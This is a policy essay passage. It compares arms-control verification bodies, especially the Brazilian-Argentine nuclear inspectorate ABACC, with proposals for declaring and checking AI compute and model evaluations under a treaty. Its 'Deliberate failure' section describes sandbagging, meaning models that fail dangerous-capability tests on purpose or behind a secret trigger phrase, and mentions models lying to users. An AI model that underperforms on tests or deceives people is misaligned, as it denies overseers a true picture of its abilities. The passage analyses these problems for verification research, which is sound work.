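In 2026 the working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, together with the annual meeting. The Shanghai talks overlapped with Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese defence ministry, that the two sides reviewed the past year under their bilateral rules for air and sea encounters and set the agenda for the 2027 working group. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* instead names a separate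 set of rules, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, and quotes the American description of the talks as "operator-to-operator". Neither article gives the number of incidents or mentions a change to the rules.

### Calls that China did not take

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them, although the two countries had agreed on a hotline in 1998.

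In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defence ministry said the American action had not created a suitable atmosphere for talking.

Chinese officials may have stayed silent in 2001 because they had no instructions and did not want to speak before their leaders had decided on a position. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is not used to routine communications without constant supervision from above. The 2023 refusal, by contrast, was deliberate, and Beijing explained it publicly.

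China also has the more general objection that preventing crises should come before controlling them. It insisted on this in an August 2023 paper on nuclear risks, and criticised countries that create crises while calling for risk reduction. On this view, a crisis line lets the United States keep sending ships and aircraft close to China and telephone when something goes wrong. The argument has some force as a complaint about American conduct, but it does not help two commanders after a collision.

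Beijing has accepted some channels. It has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and in 2024 it told the United States before testing an ICBM over the Pacific. Alberque and colleagues report that Beijing has resisted a similar formal agreement with Washington because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering. Advance notice gives leaders time to approve the wording, unlike a telephone call during a crisis.

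### What kept the channels in use

| | Risk reduction centres | Incidents at Sea | US-China maritime talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in charge | Duty officers | Naval officers | Military officers and civilian officials |
| Scope | Notifications under other agreements | Conduct of ships and aircraft | Discussion of air and sea safety |
| Routine contact | A line test every two hours | Annual review, attachés | Annual meeting, working groups |
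| Publicity | Messages confidential | Low | Public statements, confidential details |
| Under political strain | Stayed open after the New START suspension | Met after the invasion of Afghanistan | Suspended from August 2022 to April 2024 |

Putting operators in charge made the conversations more practical but did not protect them from politics. Officers also ran the US-China talks, but Beijing suspended them. In 1980 the Pentagon's civilian officials, and then the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review, but a legal adviser's argument kept it on schedule.

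The narrow scope of these arrangements probably mattered more. A watch officer can forward a launch notice without conceding anything about Ukraine, and a Soviet captain could stop shining lights at another ship's bridge without giving up any right to sail in those waters. The US-China talks are formally narrow too, but China objects to many of the American patrols themselves, so even discussing how to conduct them safely raises the larger dispute.

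Routine traffic also helps, because operators notice within hours if a tested line fails, while a yearly meeting can lapse for months before its absence matters. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) applies the same idea to the planned AI incident channel.

Low publicity makes a channel less useful for sending political signals. Beijing could show its anger over Taiwan by cancelling talks that newspapers covered, but few people would have noticed if it had stopped answering test messages. However, confidentiality also makes the navies' annual reviews hard to evaluate, because too little has been published for outsiders to check how often a complaint changed what crews did at sea.

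## A truly joint staff: the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspectorate

The commissions, message centres and naval meetings each had two national teams, so a government could stop most of the work by keeping its own team at home. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina instead set up an agency with a single staff drawn from both countries, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It checks that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons, and has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro and a liaison office in Buenos Aires.

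### From suspicion to a shared agency

Brazil and Argentina had wanted independent nuclear programmes since the 1940s. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge write that both countries hoped to power their industries, but that each also doubted the other's peaceful intentions as they competed for influence in the River Plate basin. Both learned to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power reactors, and highly enriched uranium can make a bomb. Neither country had yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept international inspection.

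In the second half of the 1980s, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil showed each other around their enrichment plants, while officials and engineers met in a joint working group. Nuclear Engineering International lists several declarations that followed. At Ezeiza in November 1988, the two governments promised to keep talking, and in Buenos Aires in July 1990 they repeated their commitment to peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Neither promise gave inspectors much to check, but the declaration at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1990 created a common accounting system for nuclear material and started reciprocal inspections.

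The IAEA's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) records that the two countries' foreign ministers signed the agreement creating ABACC in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. MercoPress' *Argentina and Brazil celebrate 25th anniversary of accord which buried nuclear rivalry* (2016) instead names the presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, as the signatories. The agreement entered into force on 12 December. The next day, both countries and ABACC signed a second agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world.

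Unlike the SCC, which had to write its procedures after it was set up, Brazil and Argentina already had an accounting system and some experience of visiting each other's plants when they hired a staff to run that system.

### Who works for whom

A commission of four governs ABACC. Each country appoints two members, a diplomat and an official from a national nuclear authority. The commission sets guidelines for a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians, who plan the inspections, keep the accounts and evaluate the results. The two most senior, the secretary and deputy secretary, swap posts every year. Eleven support staff bring the permanent organisation to 23 people, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The report gives no budget. Under the agreement with the IAEA, each party pays its own costs, and the IAEA also pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors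 request.

Each government nominates its own inspectors and the commission appoints them. They keep their jobs in the nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. In 2024 it used 55 of the 100 on its list, for an average of about ten days of inspection each. Brazilians inspect only Argentine sites, and vice versa.

Brazil and Argentina each nominate inspectors who visit only the other country's plants, so neither government has much chance to shield its own plants through its choice of inspectors. The inspectors also know how a plant works, which ABACC considers an advantage. But an Argentine engineer who inspects a Brazilian plant then returns to an employer in the same industry, which makes trade secrets a greater concern than with career inspectors.

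If the commission sees an anomaly, it has what ABACC calls "both the responsibility and the duty" to inform both governments. On paper, ABACC's commissioners therefore lack the American president's discretion to keep a suspicion quiet, but they are government appointees, and the duty depends on their recognising an anomaly.

### One accounting cycle

Nuclear accounting starts by dividing a plant into "material balance areas", where staff must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. The steps below follow the text in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991).

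Suppose a fuel factory receives a shipment of uranium on 10 March. The operator enters it in the factory's records, and the national government reports the change to ABACC, which keeps central accounts for both countries. ABACC checks the figures and must send the IAEA an "inventory change report" by 30 April, thirty days after the end of March. Inspectors later compare the reports with the factory's records, which it must keep for at least five years.

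The factory also takes a physical inventory at intervals. Inspectors choose items at random, measure them with portable instruments and send some samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has opened or moved a container since the last visit, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again.

They can then compare what the books say should be there with what is there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". The calculation for an imaginary factory might look like this:

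| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening physical inventory | 2,000 |
| Received, by the shipper's figures | +500 |
| Shipped out | −450 |
| Closing book inventory | 2,050 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | −2 |
| Adjusted book inventory | 2,048 |
| Closing physical inventory | 2,045 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

The factory weighed the incoming uranium at 498 kilograms, two less than the shipper had stated, so the accountants adjusted the books before comparing them with the inventory. Three kilograms were still missing, but not necessarily stolen, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

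Inspectors judge the gap by comparing it with the expected error. Suppose the standard uncertainty is 2 kilograms for each physical inventory, 1 kilogram for the total received and 1 kilogram for the total shipped. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 2² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.2 kilograms. A gap of 3 kilograms would be unremarkable. A gap of 12 kilograms would be almost four times the expected error, and the factory's operators would have to explain it.

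A thief could take 3 kilograms in every period and stay within the measurement error each time. Over twelve periods, the missing uranium would add up to 36 kilograms, but the uncertainty would rise only to about 5.7 kilograms, because each closing inventory is also the next period's opening inventory and most of the inventory errors cancel. A badly calibrated scale can produce the same steadily growing discrepancy, which is one reason the agreement requires plants to record estimates of both systematic and random error.

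ABACC sends the IAEA the whole calculation within thirty days of the physical inventory, with the material unaccounted for as the last entry. If ABACC believes a loss may exceed an agreed limit, it must send a special report without delay. The IAEA sends its book figures back to ABACC twice a year, so that each can find mistakes in the other's accounts.

The awkward number therefore appears on a form whether or not anyone is suspicious, and an inspector can ask about it without accusing anybody.

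### Two inspectorates at the same site

A joint agency may reassure the two neighbours but no one else, because two governments that both wanted a bomb could agree to overlook each other's cheating. The agreement with the IAEA, in force since March 1994, deals with this by having IAEA inspectors check the same plants too.

The IAEA verifies the findings of the common accounting system, partly through its own measurements. Under a protocol, each agency must reach "its own independent conclusions", but the two should also avoid unnecessary duplication. These aims are in tension, since the surest way to be independent would be for each agency to do all the work itself.

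ABACC and the IAEA share much of the fieldwork but reach their conclusions separately. They take samples together from the same randomly selected items, and the IAEA can take duplicates for its own analysis. ABACC gives the IAEA its inspection reports, and the IAEA takes ABACC's work into account when deciding how much to inspect. They also share some equipment. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Brazil and Argentina.

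Sharing equipment carries a risk, because a camera that fails or that someone has tampered with can mislead both agencies at once. The IAEA can reduce this risk by checking how the instruments work and arranging to use its own. Still, the two agencies' conclusions are not fully independent when they rest on the same recordings.

A liaison committee of the four parties meets at least once a year to review the arrangement. ABACC hosted the committee's 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026. Any party can take most kinds of dispute to a five-member arbitral tribunal if negotiation fails. The two countries and ABACC together choose two arbitrators, the IAEA chooses two, and these four elect a fifth as chairman.

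The most serious case, in which the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors rather than to arbitration. NTI writes that the IAEA would refer non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, though the agreement says only that the board "may" do so. Either way, neither Brazil nor Argentina controls the body that makes the judgment. The SCC had no such outside body to turn to during the Krasnoyarsk dispute.

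### The inspections of 2024 and 2025

ABACC's inspectors made 112 inspections in 2024, as well as 61 visits to check that plants matched their declared designs.

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Checks of physical inventories | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check plant design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
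| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Brazil had a third of the facilities but 71 percent of the inspector-days. Inspectors spent much of that time at the Angra 2 power station, where they were present almost continuously from April to September while workers moved spent fuel into dry storage. (The annual report gives the resulting rise in inspection effort as nearly 40 percent in one passage and 60 percent in another.) Across both countries, inspectors made 1,581 measurements with portable equipment, audited plant accounts 95 times and applied 1,265 seals.

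The material the inspectors watched came to 4,655 "significant quantities", a unit the IAEA sets at roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Most of it would need a great deal of further processing before it could be used in a bomb. For 2025, ABACC reported 119 inspections at 75 facilities, and the material had grown to 4,780 significant quantities. In an April 2025 talk, Marco Marzo, ABACC's secretary in 2024, said the agency had carried out more than 3,500 inspections since it began, over 350 of them unannounced (Marzo 2025).

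The secretariat found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken its commitments. Marzo writes in the foreword to the annual report that both had complied, which is a stronger claim. The secretariat's wording is better because inspectors can show that declared material is where it should be, but it is harder for them to show that there is no undeclared material elsewhere.

ABACC also says it carried out its entire verification plan during the COVID-19 pandemic. New START inspections stopped because of the pandemic and never resumed. It helped that Brazil and Argentina are neighbours and wanted their inspections to continue. But they also had a permanent staff whose job was to work out how to continue them, so nobody had to negotiate a restart.

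### The screened centrifuges at Resende

The hardest known case for this system was an enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. In the early 2000s Brazil was preparing to enrich uranium there with centrifuges that its navy had developed. These machines spin uranium gas very fast to separate the isotopes. Brazil put panels in front of them to protect what it said was a proprietary design. The IAEA wanted enough access to be sure that the plant made only low-enriched fuel.

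Brazil kept its panels, and the inspectors got access to the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges. The 1991 agreement already included ways to protect sensitive processes. A country can ask for a special material balance area around a process involving technological or commercial secrets, with the measuring points placed so that inspectors do not learn those secrets. It can also show the IAEA sensitive design documents on its own premises without handing over copies.

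A plant can be checked in this way because uranium does not disappear inside a centrifuge. Suppose that 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium go in, of which 0.711 percent is uranium-235. The plant declares that it makes fuel at 4 percent and leaves waste at 0.3 percent. If *P* is the weight of the fuel in kilograms, the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out:

0.00711 × 1,000 = 0.04*P* + 0.003 × (1,000 − *P*)

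This gives about 111 kilograms of fuel and 889 of waste. Suppose someone behind the panels secretly removes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent. That is only 0.1 percent of the total weight, so a scale might not reveal the loss. But that kilogram contains 0.9 of the 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235 that went in, almost 13 percent, so measurements of the fuel and waste should show that something is wrong.

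The calculation fails if the operator both feeds in undeclared uranium and takes out undeclared product, because neither is recorded. The pipes therefore mattered more than a view of the machines. Inspectors who can trace every connection have a good chance of finding one that should not be there, and surprise visits make it risky to add one even for a few days. Environmental samples can also reveal traces of highly enriched uranium, which would suggest that the plant has enriched uranium beyond the level needed for ordinary fuel.

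The panels kept inspectors from looking closely at the centrifuges, which made it harder to estimate how fast the plant could produce material for a bomb if Brazil ever decided to make one. Inspectors had good evidence about the plant's activity but poorer evidence about its capacity. That was probably a reasonable trade-off, because the agreement bans diversion and sets no limit on capacity.

In December 2025, ABACC held a course on Brazil's enrichment plants for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA, with the second half at Resende (ABACC 2025). In 2024, an inspection team at an enrichment plant made the first routine use of a sampling method ABACC developed, which captures uranium gas on alumina pellets so inspectors don't have to collect it as a gas.

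### Neighbours who had already made peace

The obvious objection to copying ABACC is that Brazil and Argentina had mostly settled their dispute before they created it. Their presidents had toured the sensitive nuclear plants years earlier. On this view, the agency formalized an existing reconciliation, and two governments that still distrusted each other would never have let its inspectors in.

The order of events supports this, since Alfonsín and Sarney reconciled before the joint agency existed. But reconciliation between two presidents can end with the next election, and ABACC gave their successors a routine that would have been embarrassing to cancel. Outsiders could rely on it too. Marzo says the process helped win approval for the agreement with the IAEA, and both countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

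The second difference, which is harder to overcome, is that neither country had nuclear weapons. Both could open all their nuclear material to inspection without revealing missile locations or warhead designs, and neither had a lead in weapons to protect. American and Soviet inspectors could see only part of what they checked, because both countries meant to keep their weapons. Resende is a partial exception, since Brazil had a valuable centrifuge design to hide there and still found a way to accept inspection. That makes it the more useful precedent for companies that would have to protect AI trade secrets. But a government will take fewer chances with secrets about its nuclear forces, which may affect whether the country survives a war, than with a centrifuge design that has commercial value.

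ABACC has also never had to report publicly that one of its two member states was cheating. Its record is good evidence that a joint staff can do technical work for years cheaply and with little friction, but we can learn little from it about what the six Brazilians and six Argentines would do if their governments wanted opposite findings.

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine may bring a harder test. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said ABACC's importance "will only grow" as the project advances, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*. Under Article 13 of the agreement with the IAEA, a country can take uranium out of the normal procedures while using it to propel a vessel. It must report the total quantity and composition, but the arrangement cannot require it to share classified knowledge of the vessel. Inspectors at Resende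 could measure what went in and what came out, but once a submarine takes its fuel to sea, they may have to wait years to measure it again.

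## Computing power and model tests: what could be declared and checked

ABACC's inspectors can do their work because uranium can be weighed and has to be accounted for. A standing body on AI would also need something to measure. Most proposals start with compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they perform. Some also rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A promise about compute can meet the four tests of a verifiable commitment reasonably well, at least for large data centres, but one about evaluation results fails them unless the two sides have first agreed how to run the evaluation.

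### What a government could declare

A government could declare how many AI chips it has, where its large data centres are, how much power they use, and which large training runs its companies plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), separates checks on what a government has declared from the search for what it has left out. The search covers both undeclared work in known data centres and undeclared data centres.

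Chips and training runs are fairly easy to define. American export rules sort chips by performance, and researchers count different chips in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

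Developers can get round a limit like that. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can improve a finished model with extra training that stays below the threshold, transfer abilities to it from a larger model, enlarge it after training, or give it more computing time when it answers questions. A treaty would have to specify which of these steps count towards the total. The Interim Agreement's limit on silo dimensions left a similar gap.

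A schedule for declarations would be easy to set. The parties could exchange data on chips and sites every six months and notify each other before a large training run begins. They could take doubts to a commission, as in earlier treaties. It is less clear whether one side could detect a false declaration by the other.

### Finding data centres from outside

Satellites can detect large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

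The 10 MW figure comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher with public images, but the data centres in his sample were not concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place, which nobody had seriously studied before.

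Electricity records help to narrow the search. AI chips in heavy use draw power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and most are not training AI models. An analyst can use a power record to choose which buildings to ask about, but not to show what is happening inside. Ansari found no published study of how often such methods raise a false alarm, and a commission would want to know that before it met to discuss an alarm.

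### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, so a large run may no longer need a large building. Chip production is also concentrated in a few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the nuclear trade is less concentrated, with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each controlled item.

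A register could therefore cover new chips fairly well, but millions of older ones are already in use. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. It had located the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total, but it had looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that more tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

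Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that they stay there. This needs no new technology, and Ansari rates it as deployable now but notes that it takes a lot of people. The rating is about engineering and doesn't cover whether states will admit inspectors. Russia stopped admitting inspectors under New START, although those inspections were deployable too.

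Trusted servers can also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds, for example, means the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari describes, estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The weak point is the secret key inside the chip, because anyone who extracts it can send the replies from somewhere else.

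### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a perfect count of chips does not show how they are used, because an operator can use the same chips to train a prohibited model at night and answer customers' questions in the morning.

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Software has also identified AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody was trying to deceive it. A meter inside the chip would measure computing more directly. The H100 chip already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. A secure version would take chip companies between 18 months and four years to develop, by one estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years to become common.

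Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that leaves the chips alone and watches the cables. It would work roughly like this:

1. A tap on every cable into or out of the data centre computes a hash of the data that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data.
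3. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends the data to a sealed facility, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the computation to see whether it matches the declared work.

The inspectors would need to check only a random sample of records. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

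The design also addresses the Soviet worry that delayed the CargoScan machine at Votkinsk, which was about what else the Americans would learn. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspecting side, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. Neither country has to trust a processor that the other made, which matters because nobody can reliably prove that a complex chip contains no hidden functions.

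But the taps cover only the cables they are attached to, so inspectors would still have to search the building for others. The taps do not stop a secret training run, but they make it hard to get the finished model out unnoticed. Repeating AI computations exactly is still an unsolved problem. As of June 2026 the device was only a design, although a small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration version in a few months.

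The table summarises the evidence. Most of the ratings are Ansari's, whose scale runs from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

| Declared item | Evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Satellite images | Ready above about 10 MW | Small sites look ordinary |
| Power use | Utility records, infrared images | Ready for rough estimates | Other industries look similar |
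| Chips produced and sold | Trade data, chip register | Trade data ready; register near-term | Older and smuggled chips |
| Chips at a site | Inspection | Ready | Needs many inspectors and consent |
| Chip location | Timed replies | Near-term in software | Stolen keys |
| Training runs | Cloud company records | Ready | Omits companies' own data centres |
| Training runs | Meters on chips | Needs research | Years before most chips have them |
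| Training runs | Network taps | Published design | Untapped links, exact repetition |

The evidence is therefore best on where the chips are and worst on what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. They are probably right, but this means a government has to let foreigners see more when the devices are less mature.

### What a 15 percent error could hide

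A data centre might have 100,000 chips that draw 0.7 kilowatts each. Cooling and other equipment add 40 percent, so the whole site uses 100,000 × 0.7 × 1.4 = 98,000 kilowatts, or 98 MW. If the other side can estimate this only to within 15 percent, the error could be as much as 14.7 MW, enough to power another 15,000 chips.

If each of these can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, then in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) they perform

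15,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, and Belfield gives the same figure. The chips hidden by the error could perform twice that many operations in under three months.

How much the error matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or restricting AI development. Four prohibit training runs above a certain size, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The next table shows how many hidden chips could reach each limit in 90 days.

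| Limit (operations) | Hidden chips needed | Share of a 100,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 320 | 0.3% |
| 10²⁵ | about 3,200 | 3% |
| 10²⁷ | about 320,000 | more than three times the site |

A 15 percent error is harmless under the highest limit, because 15,000 chips would need more than five years to reach that limit. Outside estimates of power use will never be accurate enough for the lowest limit.

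Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the extra chips by walking through the building, since 15,000 chips fill 1,875 servers at eight chips to a server. But instead of adding chips, the operator could use 15,000 of the declared ones for other work and report that they were serving customers. The count would still be correct, so the other side would need records of how the chips were used.

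### One model, two scores

Evaluations have a problem that comes before any question of cheating by governments. Honest testers can get very different results from the same model.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. In September the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments that a model has to work out for itself. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the tasks and passes back the model's answers. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing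 the model's working memory.

Both organisations explained how they got their numbers, and both methods are reasonable, but a treaty would need to pick one. Suppose it required notification of every model with a time horizon above 40 hours but didn't say how to measure it. The United States could say that GPT-5.6 Sol was far below the line and China that it was far above, and both could cite METR. The dispute would resemble the one over whether the SS-19 was a "heavy" missile.

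The parties would therefore have to agree on test procedures before exchanging any scores. These would need to specify the harness, the tools the model may use, its time and compute limits, how many attempts count, and what happens when it cheats. The SCC's work on defining a test "in an ABM mode" is a fair precedent for how long such agreement can take.

Laboratories in both countries could start by running the same harmless test on a model that anyone can download. If they cannot get the same score for a public model, there is little point in exchanging scores for secret models. They would also learn which details of the test affect the score, without either side revealing anything secret.

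A reproducible score may still measure the wrong thing, a point Baker and colleagues make about technical rules in general. Inspectors may be able to confirm that a model scored below some level on a risk test, but someone else has to show that models below that level are safe.

### Proving which model took the test

A government that expects a bad result could submit a weaker model. From outside, nobody can tell.

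Scher and Thiergart suggest running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip can confirm which code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it has loaded, without revealing them. The tester can then check whether the model the company later offers to customers is the one that was tested by comparing their hashes.

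Ansari describes two obstacles. Large models need several chips working together, and the chips that offer this protection could not yet extend it across a group, although Nvidia had said it would add this feature. Researchers have also broken similar protections on ordinary processors many times, and a national intelligence agency would have more resources than they did.

The parties would also need a rule for when a changed model counts as new. Companies adjust their models constantly, and the smallest change produces a completely different hash. Testers would never finish if every change required a new evaluation, but a company free to make small changes could use them to add a dangerous ability. START I had such a rule for missiles, and the dispute over the RS-24 shows how important it can be.

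### Deliberate failure

The right model can also fail a test on purpose. A developer could train it to answer questions about biological weapons badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. A model might also do this without its developer intending it, if it recognised the test and had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. This is plausible, since models already exploit unintended solutions and lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to stop them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

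Testers could first give the model a little extra training on the task. If it already has the ability, it should improve suspiciously fast. They could also compare its score with those of earlier models and with the compute used to train it. If a model used ten times as much compute as its predecessor but does worse in one dangerous subject, members should ask about it in the commission. Compute declarations would be useful for this comparison even without a limit on compute.

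None of these methods proves that a model lacks an ability. A high score shows that the model can do a task, but a low score shows only that it did not do the task in that test. A treaty that allows a model onto the market because of a low score therefore relies on the weaker evidence.

### Questions too dangerous to share

Governments will be most reluctant to share the most important tests. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon needs questions and correct answers, and the answer key could help someone build one. Sharing the key would also show the other government what the people who wrote it know. A company that had seen the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them.

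Cooperation on nuclear safety faced the same difficulty. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises work by Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Cooperation on the more complex safety technologies needed close technical contact and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

Sealed testing would help. One side supplies the model, the other supplies the questions, and only the score comes out, much as inspectors at Resende could measure uranium without seeing the centrifuges. The side that wrote the questions could hand over a hash of them beforehand to prove that it did not change them. But the developer could not check whether the questions were fair, so it would have little basis for contesting a bad score. It might be easier for each government to test its own models with its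 own dangerous questions and declare only whether the models crossed an agreed level. That would protect the secrets, but the other side could verify much less.

### Who would run the system

*An International Agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains one of the most detailed treaty drafts. The institute believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably lead to human extinction. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

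An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China. The council somewhat resembles a consultative commission, and the technical body could become a joint secretariat if its staff worked for both governments. The draft also allows each country to gather its own intelligence, as the SALT agreements did with national technical means.

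A disagreement would have much higher stakes than one in the SCC, which could impose no penalty. Under this draft, countries could respond to a violation with sanctions and, if those failed, act to disrupt the other side's AI development. The parties would have to follow a dispute process, partly to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions" of this kind.

The commission would also have little time to act. The 15,000 hidden chips from the illustration would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 46 hours. START I allowed up to 24 days between an urgent request and the opening of a special session. In 24 days the same chips would perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a commission on that timetable would be discussing a finished model. Inspectors already in the building, as the draft proposes for the first years, would make more difference than a faster exchange of letters.

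Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would begin with evaluations and only later check compliance and inspect data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow a country to import the best chips only if it complied with the agency's rules. This gives governments a practical reason to join, but it works best on countries that need to import chips, and China is working hard to end its need for imports.

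The Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan suggests how China might see such a proposal. Under the plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. They expect rivals to react the same way to any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

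Koopmanschap and Barten looked only at the technical side of verification. They did not address who would run a verification system, what would trigger a response to a violation, or how the parties would settle disputes.

### Limits that go out of date

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker every year, because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *An International Agreement* uses an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. A limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two to rule out models of the same ability. After a little more than four years it would fall below 10²², where the draft's monitoring begins. Training would also become harder to detect, because a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, and satellites would no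 longer reliably find the building that housed them.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven on its own.

The draft would therefore restrict research that would make training more efficient. Its supporters say they dislike this restriction but see no alternative. It would be the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. Inspectors would depend on interviews, informants and intelligence to find out who was working on what. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would reduce the task, but it would still be difficult.

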